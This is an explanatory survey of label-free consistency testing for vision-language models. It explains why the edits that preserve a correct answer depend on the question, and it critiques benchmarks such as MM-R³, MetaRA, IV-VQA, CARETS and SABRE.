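# Task-dependent equivalence sets for testing whether vision-language models answer consistently

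## Why equivalence depends on the question

A vision-language model takes an image and a text as input and produces a text answer or a decision. In visual question answering, a common task for these models, the model receives a photo, chart or scanned page with a question about it and answers in words. Developers usually measure performance by comparing the model's answers with answers that people wrote beforehand. In a consistency test, the tester instead makes several versions of one image-question pair, for instance by shifting the image slightly or rewording the question, and checks whether the model's answers to them agree.

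Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small openly available model, whether an image contained two monarch butterflies. It answered "yes", but when they shifted the image two pixels to the left, it answered "no". The shift neither added nor removed a butterfly, so one of the two answers must be wrong, and a tester can know this without counting the butterflies.

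The method's main appeal is that it needs no labelled answers, which are slow and expensive to collect. Yuan, Wang and colleagues, in *Perception Matters*, tested ten visual question answering models this way and found more than 4.9 million wrong answers without labelling any by hand. The principle comes from software engineering, where it is called metamorphic testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed it for programs whose output is hard to check. The tester runs the program again on a related input and checks a relation that must hold between the two outputs. For example, a program that finds the shortest route through a network of two-way roads must report the same distance from x to y as from y to x, whatever that distance is.

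The relation for roads follows from the meaning of distance, but a tester who edits a picture has to establish that the edit did not change the correct answer, which depends on what the question is about.

### Correct answers before and after an edit

Let A(I, q) stand for the set of all answers that are correct for image I and question q. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTEST*, use a set of this kind, and for good reason: many questions have more than one right answer, such as "bike" and "bicycle", and a model that moves from one to the other has not made a mistake. An edit t, which turns the image I into t(I), preserves the answer to q when

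A(t(I), q) = A(I, q).

A rewording that turns q into q′ must satisfy A(I, q′) = A(I, q). A variant that changes both the image and the question needs its own check, A(t(I), q′) = A(I, q), because two edits that preserve the answer on their own can change it when combined.

The question q appears on both sides of the equation, so whether greyscale conversion preserves the answer depends on the question. *Feature Dropout* (Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about image edits used in training. Developers routinely shift hue and brightness, but a model needs colour to tell some bird species apart and brightness to judge the time of day. *Inductive Biases for Low Data VQA* (Askarian, Abbasnejad and colleagues) makes the same point about visual question answering. Flipping an image can change the answer to a question about what is on the left of a cube, and a random crop can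 remove objects that the model needs to count to answer a "how many" question.

The condition requires the tester to know only that A(I, q) has stayed the same, not what it contains. For example, the tester can know that shifting the butterflies leaves their number unchanged without counting them.

Equal answer sets are still not enough to make two inputs equivalent in a useful sense. "Has the same correct answers as" is a valid equivalence relation. It has the three properties that *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) lists: every input is related to itself (reflexivity), the relation runs in both directions (symmetry), and if a is equivalent to b and b to c, then a is equivalent to c (transitivity). Any such relation sorts all inputs into separate classes, but here the classes are too large. A beach photo with the question "Is there a dog?"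 and an X-ray with the question "Is this bone broken?" fall into the same class whenever both answers are "yes". A model that answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other has made an error, but the tester could only find that out by looking up both answers, which loses the advantage of the method. The disagreement also would not show what had caused the error, since the inputs differ in both image and question.

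An equivalence set therefore needs a list of permitted edits and a requirement that the correct answer stay the same. Because every variant is made from the original by a listed edit, the tester can use that edit to argue that the answer should not change, and to look for the cause when the model's answers disagree. The answer requirement excludes variants whose edits do change the correct answer. The tester starts with a question and looks for edits that leave its correct answer unchanged, whereas Dubois and colleagues start with an equivalence between inputs and ask which prediction tasks are invariant under it.

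### One photo, five questions

An edit to an image can leave the correct answer to a question unchanged, or it can change it to another definite answer. *MUTANT* (2020) gives the example of removing a person from a photo when the question is how many people it shows. An edit can also remove the evidence needed to determine the answer.

In an invented example, a street photo 1,600 pixels wide shows a red bus in the middle of the road, facing the camera. The route number, 18, is on the front of the bus in white digits 60 pixels high, with the 1 drawn as a plain stroke. A small street sign touching the right edge of the picture reads "Mill Lane" in letters 16 pixels high. A cyclist rides about a third of the way in from the left edge. The tester can convert the photo to greyscale, shrink it to a quarter of its width and height, mirror it, crop a twentieth off each side, or reword the question.

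| Question (answer) | Greyscale | Shrunk to a quarter | Mirrored | Light crop | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the large vehicle? (a bus) | Keeps: shape is enough | Keeps: the bus is still large | Keeps: a mirrored bus is a bus | Keeps: the bus is central | Keeps: "Which type of vehicle is the large one?" |
| What colour is the bus? (red) | **Lost:** no colour remains | Keeps: a smaller bus is as red | Keeps: colour has no direction | Keeps: the bus is central | Keeps: "Which colour is the bus?" |
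| What is the route number? (18) | Keeps: white digits on darker paint | Keeps: digits are 15 pixels high | **Changes:** it now reads 81 | Keeps: the digits are central | Keeps: "Which route is the bus on?" |
| What is the street called? (Mill Lane) | Keeps: the letters still contrast | **Lost:** letters are 4 pixels high | **Doubtful:** letters run backwards | **Lost:** most of the name is gone | Keeps: "What is the name of the street?" |
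| On which side of the picture is the cyclist? (left) | Keeps: position needs no colour | Keeps: the cyclist is still visible | **Changes:** now on the right | Keeps: the cyclist is well inside the frame | **Doubtful:** "On which side of the bus is the cyclist?" |

*Invented example: what each edit does to the correct answer.*

Each of the five edits changes the correct answer to at least one question, and only the question about the vehicle keeps the same answer under all five. A tester who wants a single list of edits for every question about this photo would have to discard all five or accept sets in which some variants have a different correct answer from the original.

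The tester has to decide whether to keep the variants in the two doubtful cells. A patient reader can decipher mirror writing, so the mirrored sign keeps its answer only if the tester counts that skill as part of the task. In the cyclist question, the bus faces the camera, so its own left side is on the right of the picture. A sensible person could answer the reworded question either way, which expands the set of correct answers from "left" to "left" and "right". Leaving such variants out slightly reduces the test's coverage, but keeping them mixes the test's errors into the model's score.

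Treating slightly cropped images as equivalent can easily let a few bad variants into the set. Rosenfeld and colleagues cropped up to 16 pixels from each side of their images and judged that, for the vast majority, this removed nothing the question needed. That is plausible for so small a crop, but the exceptions will be concentrated among questions about things at the edge of the frame, like the street sign here.

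A consistency test can reward wrong answers when a change to the image removes the information needed to answer the question. If a photo of a red bus is converted to greyscale, the correct answer to "What colour is the bus?" is that the colour cannot be determined, but yes/no and multiple-choice formats often do not offer that option. A test that expects the same answer for both images would pass a model that keeps answering "red", perhaps because many buses in its training data were red, and fail a model that gives the correct answer for each image.

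### Slight edits add up

Each cell of the table covers one edit applied once. Test generators often apply several edits in a row, and a rule such as "a slight blur does no harm" then fails. With the standard Gaussian blur, the radii of successive blurs combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a hundred blurs of radius 1 have the same effect as a single blur of radius 10. Suppose that the blur of radius 10 makes the street name unreadable. If each small blur had preserved the answer, then by transitivity the last image would have the same correct answer as the first. It does not, so at least one of the small blurs must have changed the answer set, even though all hundred were identical.

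Tamkin and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which repeated brightness shifts eventually turn any image completely black or white. Pictures of different things then become identical, so no single label can be right for all of them.

The remedy is to measure severity from the original image, not from the previous step. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) did this in *DeepHunter*, a tool that tests image classifiers by repeatedly mutating images. They assume that one edit with suitable settings is safe, but they don't assume this about a sequence of edits. The tool may shift, scale, shear or rotate an image only once. It may change contrast, brightness, blur and noise repeatedly, as long as the result stays close to a reference image, which is the original or, after a geometric edit, the image that edit produced. A result counts as close if the edits changed only a small fraction of the pixels,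 by any amount, or if no pixel changed by more than a set fraction of the full brightness range. Without such limits, the images degenerate. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (2021) describes how an earlier tool, DeepTest, could repeatedly apply geometric edits to the same image until the output was aberrant. More recently, *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) chains edits such as rotation, scaling and downsampling, and searches for the smallest magnitudes that produce the largest change in the model's output.

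A pixel limit is a poor guide to what people can still see. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set their limits by experiment. About 2,000 participants saw original and edited images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they contained a car. The researchers scored the visible damage to each edited image on a scale that starts at 0, for changes that are invisible or improve the image, and approaches 1 as the image loses its information. The limit was the score at which human accuracy fell significantly. For photos from ImageNet, a large image collection, it was 0.98 for defocus blur and 0.48 for random colour changes. People can evidently recognise a car through almost any blur, but we would not expect them to read its number plate through the same blur. Hu and colleagues therefore treat their data as specific to one task, one kind of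 image and one kind of edit. The questions about the vehicle and the street name in the street photo also need separate limits.

### Two kinds of test

When an edit keeps the correct answer the same, the tester can run an invariance test, in which the model's answer should also stay the same. An edit that changes the correct answer in a known way allows an equivariance test, in which the model's answer should change to match. Mirroring the street photo changes the correct answer to the cyclist question from "left" to "right", so it suits an equivariance test but not an invariance test. Only an edit that makes the question unanswerable is of no use for either test.

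Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, put both kinds into one formula. They work with charts, where a program can compute the exact correct answer a* from the underlying data D. An edit g to the data comes with a rule φ that turns the old correct answer into the new one:

a*(g(D), q) = φ(a*(D, q)).

If g doubles every value in a series, φ doubles the value the question asks for. An invariance test is the special case in which φ leaves the answer unchanged. Both tests work without labels, because the tester can apply φ to the model's first answer and compare the result with the model's second answer.

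Tests that expect the same answer and tests that expect a different one can produce opposite results for the same model. Yuan and colleagues covered an object in a photo with a white patch and asked counting and yes/no questions about other objects. The answers should have stayed the same, and VisualBERT, an early vision-language model, failed only 0.3% of these tests. When the researchers covered one of the objects being counted, so that the count should have dropped by one, the model failed 99.56% of the tests. It answered "0" to most counting questions, and invariance tests don't detect errors that stay the same across all variants.

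### Scores

Two rates summarise an invariance test, and they can differ widely. The per-variant change rate is the share of all variants on which the model's answer differs from its answer to the original. The any-change rate is the share of originals for which at least one variant changes the model's answer.

If the tester treated all 25 cells for the invented street photo as invariance tests, even a perfect model would look inconsistent by these measures, only because of the test. The model would have to change its answer in the five cells marked "lost" or "changes", so its per-variant change rate would be at least 20%. Four of the five questions have such a cell, so the any-change rate would be 80%.

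Rosenfeld and colleagues report both rates for 27 image edits on NaturalBench, a set of questions about natural photos. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 7% of the variants changed the answer, but 36% of the originals had at least one variant that did. If each variant had an independent 7% chance of changing the answer, about 86% of the originals would be affected. The observed figure is much lower because the changes are concentrated in a minority of originals, which have about five answer-changing variants each on average, while the other 64% have none.

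The any-change rate also depends on how many variants the tester makes. In the same experiment, rescaling, with one variant per image, had a rate of 8% by both measures. Horizontal shifts, with eight variants, changed 6% of the answers, but 17% of the originals had at least one changed answer. Shifts therefore look about twice as harmful as rescaling by the any-change rate, but slightly less harmful by the per-variant rate. Rewordings show the same gap. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compares eight phrasings of a question about an object's colour on three models. On average, a rephrased question gave the same result as the original wording 93.9% of the time, but all eight phrasings agreed in only 81.7% of cases.

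Neither rate measures correctness, although stability and correctness are related. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 88% of the NaturalBench questions where it kept its answer under every image edit, compared with 79% of all questions.

A stricter score counts an original as passed only if the model answers it and all its variants correctly. This catches stable errors but requires labels. *Tinted Frames* (2026) uses a related measure, which takes questions that a model has answered correctly in open form, recasts each as a yes/no question and as a multiple-choice question, and counts a failure if the model gets either wrong. On GQA, a visual question answering dataset, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma3 and GLM4.1V failed on more than 15% of the questions. Comparing the raw answers would have been useless here. When "What colour is the bus?" becomes "Is the bus red?", the correct answer changes from "red" to "yes",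 so by the definitions above the recast question belongs to an equivariance test, even though it is about the same fact.

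## One list of edits for every question: MM-R³ and MetaRA

The simplest way to build equivalence sets is to choose one list of edits and apply it to every image-question pair. This scales to tens of thousands of variants because nobody has to check each question, but it assumes that no edit changes the correct answer to any question. MM-R³, a 2024 benchmark, makes this assumption safer by asking only one fixed question for each kind of image edit. MetaRA, a 2026 testing framework, applies its edits to the varied questions of six existing datasets.

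### How MM-R³ makes its variants

*MM-R³* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2024) has three tests, each with its own images. The first, question rephrasing, uses 760 images from InfographicVQA, a set of questions about infographics, and OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 each question with its correct answer and asked for three rewordings that would have the same answer, for a total of 3,516. Supplying the answer is a sensible safeguard, but it doesn't guarantee that the rewordings are equivalent. One original question asks how many organisations do not plan to use social media when screening employees. Two of its three rewordings ask about organisations that do not use it now or have no plans to, which is a larger group if some current non-users intend to start.

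The second test, image restyling, uses four altered copies of each of 600 outdoor landmark photos and 732 indoor photos, 5,328 copies in all. Three copies imitate the colours and textures of an artwork or pattern, using filters called Candy, Mosaic and Udnie, and the fourth is greyscale. Chou and colleagues preferred these changes to ordinary shifts and crops because developers often use shifts and crops in training, so a model might already have learned to handle them.

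The third test, context reasoning, hides an object that covers 10% to 25% of a photo. Each of 1,500 photos from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, has three versions with masks of different shapes, colours and line patterns. The model has to answer "What kind of object is in the masked region?", which makes no sense for the unedited photo. Each equivalence set can therefore include only the masked versions.

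Whether the masked versions of a photo are equivalent is debatable. When people took the test on 100 of the photos, 95% of their answer pairs agreed, although only 66% of their answers contained the annotated label. People evidently share a best guess, which supports comparing the answers. But the masks hide different amounts of the object, and GPT-4V tended to decline to answer when a mask hid most of it, which is reasonable there but would be a poor response to a lightly masked photo. Some models also named the mask itself, as in "a green square", which correctly answers the literal question.

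### What MM-R³ asks about restyled images

Chou and colleagues pair every restyled image with the same instruction, "Please describe the place in the image in two sentences." This keeps out questions about the colour of a bus, the material of a wall or the words on a sign without any screening. Other testers use varied questions but keep only those whose answers do not depend on colour.

A fixed instruction removes the problem from the questions but not from the answers, because an open description can mention anything visible. This affects the benchmark's consistency score, which is based on how similar the answers are. A language model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and two answers count as consistent if their similarity exceeds 0.7. The score is the share of answer pairs that pass, and it compares the variants only with one another, not with the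 original. If three of four answers agree and the fourth differs from them, three of the six pairs fail and the score drops to 50%.

BLIP-2, an openly available model, described the four copies of an office photo as follows:

- Candy: "a painting of an office with a desk and a chair"
- Mosaic and Udnie: "an office with a large window"
- Greyscale: "this is a black and white photo of an office"

All four answers identify the office, so accuracy is 100%. The consistency score is 16.7%, because only one of the six pairs of answers, the identical pair, passes. The greyscale copy is a black and white photo and the Candy copy does look like a painting, so the model loses marks for correctly describing what the edits did.

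Chou and colleagues also trained a small add-on module to make models more consistent. With the module, BLIP-2 answered "office" for all four copies and scored 100% for both consistency and accuracy. LLaVA-1.5, another open model, answered "living room" all four times with the module, so it scored 100% for consistency and 0% for accuracy.

The researchers checked a sample of 300 rewordings and 300 restyled images by hand and judged 93% of the rewordings and 86% of the restyled images equivalent, which they take as evidence of high quality. But the score compares pairs, and if the faulty copies were spread at random, about 26% of restyled pairs would contain at least one. That would be enough to explain every disagreement by the most consistent model, GPT-4o, which agreed with itself on 80% of pairs. A faulty copy need not change the answer to such a general question, so the real effect is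 probably smaller, but the check did not measure it. The researchers also did not remove the faulty copies, since the test set still contains four restyled copies of every photo.

### Results on MM-R³

Besides the pairwise score, Chou and colleagues report average similarity without a threshold, similarity to the reference answer, and accuracy. An answer counts as correct only if it contains the reference answer word for word. The table gives accuracy and the pairwise consistency score for six of the nine models, all of which date from 2024 or earlier.

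| Model | Rephrased: accuracy | Rephrased: consistency | Restyled: accuracy | Restyled: consistency | Masked: accuracy | Masked: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 61% | 16% | 80% | 52% | 49% |
| GPT-4V | 50% | 55% | 10% | 53% | 33% | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 58% | 14% | 53% | 55% | 45% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 36% | 55% | 8% | 23% | 20% | 31% |
| MoE-LLaVA | 29% | 45% | 13% | 70% | 25% | 39% |
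| BLIP-2 | 25% | 48% | 13% | 38% | 28% | 82% |

*Accuracy and consistency on MM-R³, from Chou and colleagues.*

On masked objects, BLIP-2 was by far the most consistent model, but 72% of its answers were wrong. Gemini was about half as consistent, though it was correct twice as often.

Models often choose their words partly at random, so the researchers also gave each model the same input four times to see how much of the disagreement came from the edits. In the restyling test, GPT-4V's answers agreed in 98% of pairs when the input stayed the same and in 53% when the style varied, so the restyling had an effect. In the masking test, the figures were 37% and 34%, so almost all of GPT-4V's inconsistency there would have occurred without any change of mask.

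The four styles also differ greatly in how much they degrade an image. Qwen-VL-Chat gave the correct label for 14.7% of greyscale images but only 3.5% of Mosaic images. The same filter also does more damage to a smaller image. When the researchers resized the photos to 224 by 224 pixels before restyling them, MoE-LLaVA's consistency was 42%, compared with 75% at 1,024 by 1,024. Using a fixed list of filters therefore does not control how much of each image's content is preserved.

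### Training a model to agree with itself

The same four researchers then used variants of this kind to change the models' answers. Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, adjust a model separately for each test input, without knowing the correct answer. The model first answers all the variants. The method then computes two penalties:

- The agreement penalty compares the word probabilities behind each pair of answers and grows as they diverge.
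- The consensus penalty groups answers with similar wording, takes the most frequent answer in the largest group as a target, and grows as the model's output on any variant departs from that target.

A weighted sum of the two guides a few small updates to the model's final layer. The best setting gives the consensus penalty twice the weight of the other term. One version of the method always makes two updates, while the other makes up to four and keeps the weights from the stage at which the answers agree most.

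With the second version, Qwen2-VL's consistency on restyled images rose from 62% to 99%, while its accuracy rose only from 21.1% to 22.6%. On masked objects, consistency rose from 35% to almost 100% and accuracy from 29.1% to 30.4%. Accuracy rose more on rewordings, from 67% to 72%. In the published version, Chou and colleagues added two models whose consistency on restyled images improved much less. InternVL3 went from 51% to 57%, and Idefics2 stayed at 66%. They also adapted models on newly made variants and tested them on the benchmark's own variants. Qwen2-VL still reached 96% consistency on restyled images, so the gain does not depend on adapting to the test images.

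The consensus can be right or wrong. For a road sign, a model answered "roundabout" to two wordings of a question and "13th street" to the third, and the method corrected the third. For a photo of a TV studio, the model called only the greyscale copy a "studio" and described the other three as a living room or an office. After two updates, it called all four a living room, so the most common answer had replaced the best one.

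That can happen even when all variants are valid. If one is not, the method raises consistency by training the model to ignore a real difference. If a model calls the bus red in three colour copies of the street photo and correctly answers "I can't tell" for a greyscale copy, the method would push it to answer "red" for all four. If the street sign were too small to read in three copies, the method would push the model to answer "I can't tell" for the fourth too, even though the name is readable there.

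Something similar probably happens on the benchmark itself. The manual check found that 14% of the sampled restyled images were not equivalent to the originals, yet the adapted Qwen2-VL gives matching answers in 99% of pairs. It must therefore give the same answer for most of the non-equivalent images too. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not correct a model's systematic biases, but the method doesn't check that variants are equivalent before it enforces agreement.

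### MetaRA's four relations

*MetaRA* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines four relations, each of which pairs a reworded question with an edited image and requires the answer to stay the same. A language model rewords the question, ordinary image software makes the simpler edits, and the image generator Stable Diffusion changes backgrounds and styles.

The researchers applied the relations to two families of questions. The knowledge-based questions, from Encyclopedic-VQA and InfoSeek, require facts not in the picture, such as the year a vehicle was invented. The text-reading questions, from DocVQA, InfographicVQA, ChartQA and TextVQA, are about words and numbers in documents, infographics, charts and photos.

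MetaRA counts a model as robust on a question only if it answers the original and all variants correctly. This rule uses the datasets' labels, although Xu and colleagues present the framework as a way to test without labelled answers. The rule also penalizes models for faulty variants. If 14% of variants were faulty, as in the MM-R³ sample, and the faults fell at random, about 45% of sets of four variants would contain at least one. A model that reacted correctly to every faulty variant would fail all those sets.

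Like the any-change rate, this rule depends on the number of variants. The framework assigns more variants to questions it rates as difficult, so those questions would look less robust even if each variant were equally easy to pass.

For their main results, Xu and colleagues use a failure rate, the share of variants that a model answers incorrectly, which is less sensitive to single faults. Among 18 systems tested on knowledge-based questions, it ranged from 5.8% for a recent system built on InternVL3 to 12.5% for LLaVA-1.5. Among 13 systems tested on text-reading questions, it ranged from 8.0% for TextHawk2 to 14.4% for LLaVA-1.5. The averages by relation show where the two families differ:

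| Image edit, combined with a reworded question | Knowledge-based questions | Text-reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, slight rotation or scaling | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Local change of colour or texture, or partial covering; for text-rich images, a mirror flip instead | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| New background or artistic style | 9.1% | 9.3% |
| Added caption, label or watermark | 5.8% | 13.5% |

*Average failure rates for MetaRA's four relations, from Xu and colleagues.*

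### Which of MetaRA's edits are safe

Xu and colleagues did adapt one edit to the task, but unfortunately they replaced the local changes with a mirror flip for images with a lot of text. The same flip turned route 18 into 81 in the street photo and made the answer for the street sign doubtful.

MetaRA's own example is a photo of a book called *Vermont Beautiful*. After the photo was flipped, the model gave the title as "TNOMREV LUFITUAEB". MetaRA counts this as a failure, although it accurately transcribes the letters from left to right. The rewording of the question makes that verdict harder to justify. The original question asked for the title of the book, and one could argue that mirroring a photo doesn't change the book's title. The new question asked for the title "written on this book", which can be read as a request to copy the visible letters. Either edit alone might preserve the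 correct answer, but together they make the transcription defensible.

The researchers knew about this effect. They chose the flip to test how models cope with geometric changes that affect text, and they attribute the high failure rates on text-reading questions mainly to it. The flip is a legitimate test of whether a model can read mirror writing, but it is weaker evidence that a model is unstable. The 11.3% also cannot be compared directly with the 7.2% for knowledge-based questions, because the two figures come from different edits.

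Adding text to the image is also much riskier for text-reading questions. A caption in the corner doesn't change when a vehicle was invented, but it gives a second possible answer to "What does the label say?" The gap between 5.8% and 13.5% could mean that the models are worse at understanding text in images, that the variants are less valid, or both. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the models.

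Local changes can alter the answer to a knowledge-based question when it depends on precise identification. Encyclopedic-VQA asks about fine-grained categories, and a small change to a bird's plumage may turn it into another species. A new background can change the answer to a question about the place, though it is harmless if the question is about an object in the foreground. Style transfer keeps a dog recognisable but could make small print in a document illegible. The failure rate for new styles and backgrounds is nearly the same for both families, which suggests that such damage was rare or mild. Brightness changes, slight rotations and scaling are the safest edits on the list, as long as any text stays large enough to read.

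All these rates are hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues give the model the original and its variants as one sequence, repeating the test with the inputs in different orders. A model given the unmirrored book in the same sequence may read the title from that image. This could explain why the average failure rate for mirrored text is only 11.3%, and the rates may understate how often the edits change a model's answer when it is given each variant alone.

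### What a fixed list buys

A fixed list of edits allows testing at a large scale because no one has to examine each question. MM-R³ contains about 87,000 variants, including its training data, and MetaRA covers six datasets and about 30 systems with four relations. A fixed list also makes results comparable, since the same edits are used for every model, including new ones tested years later.

Faulty variants can distort comparisons between models because they do not necessarily lower every model's score equally. As the greyscale bus showed, a faulty variant can penalise a model for answering correctly and pass one that answers incorrectly. Faulty variants also distort comparisons between tasks, because the same edit may be valid for nearly all questions of one kind but few of another.

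MetaRA's results do not show how large this distortion is. Xu and colleagues report that their framework ranks models in the same order as Yuan and colleagues' earlier method. However, on Encyclopedic-VQA they list LLaVA-1.5 as the least robust model even though its failure rate, 16.0%, is the lowest of the four compared. Even a perfect match between the rankings would not show that the variants were valid, since both methods could make the same mistakes.

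Evidence from text-only models suggests that the errors can be substantial. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual check of 967 cases in which a model had broken an expected relation. Only 62% were real faults, and the most common cause of false alarms was the edit to the input. The share of real faults could be higher or lower for images, but neither MM-R³ nor MetaRA includes a similar check of the failures it counts. When Duan and colleagues reran MetaRA for comparison, they used only the relations that suited their setting.

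Chou and colleagues partly defend MM-R³. They measure average behaviour under changes an ordinary user might make, not the worst case an attacker could find. A few faulty variants affect an average less than they affect a rule that requires every answer to be right. Chou and colleagues also concede that not every application needs such strict consistency. Xu and colleagues conclude from the gap between their two families of questions that testers need "task-aware evaluation strategies". A separate list of edits for each dataset would help but would not be enough, because a single dataset can ask for both the colour of a bus and its route number.

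## Removing what the question does not need: IV-VQA and CARETS

A tester can also choose edits for each question, changing only the parts of the image that the answer does not depend on. If the tester paints the cyclist out of the street photo, the bus is still red.

More precisely, a region R of an image I is sufficient for a question q if A(t(I), q) = A(I, q) for every permitted edit t that leaves R untouched. The required size of R depends on the permitted edits as well as the question. Suppose the question is "Is there a dog?" and the edits can only remove objects. If the photo shows a dog, the region containing the dog is sufficient. If it doesn't, the tester may remove anything, because removing objects can't create a dog. But if the edits can also add objects, the answer "no" depends on the whole image.

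To find such a region automatically, a program needs the objects' positions and a way to identify which objects the question refers to. The positions come from object annotations, which are labelled outlines or boxes that people have drawn around objects. The program can match these objects to the question using a list of words for each kind of object, or it can generate the question from a scene graph, which lists the objects in an image with their attributes and relations.

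### Painting out objects: IV-VQA and CV-VQA

Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019), in *Towards Causal VQA*, built two test sets from VQA v2, a large collection of questions about COCO photos. COCO supplies outlines for objects in 80 categories. For the first set, IV-VQA (for "invariant"), a program chose an object to remove from

O_I − (O_I ∩ O_QA),

where O_I is the set of categories in the image and O_QA the set of categories that the question or its answer mentions. A handmade word list links everyday words to categories, so "biker", "lady" and "he" all protect people from removal.

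The program skipped objects that covered 10% or more of the image, because the network that filled the gaps distorted the picture when the gaps were larger. It also skipped objects that overlapped too much with an object mentioned in the question. The researchers kept only questions on which all ten human answers agreed, and ended up with about 376,000 edited image-question pairs.

CV-VQA (for "covariant") contains counting questions. The program erased one of the counted objects, so the correct answer fell from n to n − 1, making this an equivariance test. The researchers used only photos in which the number of outlined objects matched the human answer.

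They tested three models typical of the time: a basic one (CNN+LSTM), one that weights some parts of the image more than others (SAAA), and one that splits a question into steps (SNMN).

| Model | Accuracy on unedited images | IV-VQA: answer changed | CV-VQA: count did not fall by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 60.2% | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| SAAA | 70.3% | 7.9% | 78.4% |
| SNMN | 66.0% | 6.5% | 78.9% |

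*Accuracy on the IV-VQA originals and failure rates on both sets, from Agarwal and colleagues.*

As in Yuan and colleagues' tests, the models did far worse when the correct answer changed. In one example from Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz's *Supplementary- Towards Causal VQA*, all three models counted one plane in the air both before and after the program erased it. Training on such pairs lowered the CV-VQA failure rates to between 44% and 51%, while accuracy on the original counting questions dropped by less than two percentage points.

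More than a third of the changed answers on IV-VQA went from wrong to right. Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had relied on the removed object, since a random disturbance would almost never produce the right answer out of 3,000 possible ones. That argument is too strong, because on a yes/no question a model that changes a wrong answer will nearly always give the right one.

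Their human check is more convincing because it examined the counted failures. The researchers sampled 4,960 of the edited pairs on which at least one model had changed its answer, covering 65 question types. Three people judged whether the expected answer was correct for each edited image, and all three said yes for 91.3%. If the sample is typical, these judgments imply that faulty edits explain at most about 9% of the counted changes. The true figure could be somewhat higher, since people may accept a proposed answer that they would not have given themselves.

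### Keeping only what the question names: CARETS

*CARETS* (Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan, 2022) avoids the word list by generating its questions. Its program fills nearly 200 templates with objects and attributes from GQA's scene graphs, so each question is linked to the boxes it refers to. It produced more than 190,000 pairs for six tests. A pair counts as consistent if the two answers agree or, in tests where the correct answer changes, if they differ.

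| Test | Change | Correct answer | Six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The same question from another template | Same | 69–86% | 97% |
| Order | "A van or a truck" becomes "a truck or a van" | Same | 59–71% | 99% |
| Broader or narrower term | "Jogging woman" becomes "jogging person", or the reverse | Same | 70–83% | 94% |
| Visual obfuscation | Blurred, masked or cropped background | Same | 79–84% | 89% |
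| Antonym | "Short" becomes "long" | Opposite | 11–71% | 89% |
| Negation | "Any apples" becomes "no apples" | Opposite | 18–28% | 89% |

*Consistency on CARETS, from Jimenez and colleagues.*

The test with broader and narrower terms shows that equivalence can depend on the correct answer as well as the question. If a photo shows a jogging woman, it also shows a jogging person, so a "yes" stays correct when the question uses the broader term. A "no" is only certain to stay correct when the new term is narrower. The program therefore needed the correct answer to choose the rewording.

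The antonym and negation tests are less reliable. A table of medium length is neither short nor long, and "no" in reply to "Are there no apples?" can mean that there are none. But people did well on the negation test, so ambiguity cannot explain the models' scores on it. The main cause seems to be a lack of training on such questions. When Jimenez and colleagues added 95,000 template questions to the training data of one model, LXMERT, its negation score rose from 28% to about 90%, and its accuracy on GQA hardly changed.

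For the visual test, the program kept the boxes around the objects in the question and obscured or removed the rest of the image in five ways. It blurred the background at three strengths, replaced it with an average colour, or cropped the image to the smallest rectangle containing the boxes. When the question asked about an absent object, the program kept one or two random objects instead. This is valid because something absent from the whole photo is absent from every part of it.

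LXMERT, the most accurate model, answered 69.6% of the questions correctly with the full image, 66–67% with a blurred or masked background, and 61.8% after cropping. The other five models never lost more than 1.6 points. Yet all six changed their answers in 16–21% of pairs, so many of the gains and losses must have cancelled out.

People changed their answers in 11% of pairs, about three times as often as they did for rephrased questions. Evidently, either the boxes left out something that people sometimes use or the edits made the images harder to interpret. In either case, a model as stable as people would still show more than half of the inconsistency that the researchers measured.

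### Generative editing: BEAF and SABRE

Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) used object removal in *BEAF* to test vision-language models built on large language models, such as LLaVA-1.5. They erased objects from 500 COCO photos to make 1,727 edited ones, and asked the models whether various objects were present. Six models changed only 5–7% of their answers about objects that had not been edited. They were right about the removed object both before and after the edit in only 11–53% of cases, mostly because they kept answering "yes" after the object was gone.

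These datasets could contain only objects that someone had already photographed and outlined. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) generates the images as well. A person describes what to test, and GPT-5.4 turns the description into a specification with prompts, questions and expected answers. An image generator makes a base image, and an image editor changes the target while preserving everything else. In one case, the base image shows a roll of masking tape on a warehouse shelf, and the edit replaces it with a bagel. The model being tested must say whether each image shows the tape and whether it shows the bagel, and it passes only if all four answers are correct.

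Gemini 3.5 Flash first answers the questions, and the pipeline discards the cases the model gets right. Human reviewers then check that the requested change is present, that unrelated content is intact and that the expected answers match the images. They can reject a case, correct its question or answer, or repair a small area of the image. In a repair, the editor redraws only a marked patch, and the software blends the patch's edges into the original image.

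Lan and colleagues estimate that 50 of every 100 candidate cases of the tape-and-bagel kind reach the reviewers, who accept 30 as they are, accept 10 after repair, and reject 10. About 40% of Gemini's apparent failures therefore involve a defective case, so the results would be misleading without the check. The process costs about $20 in model use and takes 35 to 70 minutes of human work per 100 candidates.

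The finished benchmark, SABRE-Prior, has four sets of 100 cases:

- Context, which includes the bagel, puts unexpected objects in familiar scenes. Six models from the first half of 2026 passed 0–10% of cases.
- Texture gives objects unusual materials, such as a furry mug. The models passed 28–52%.
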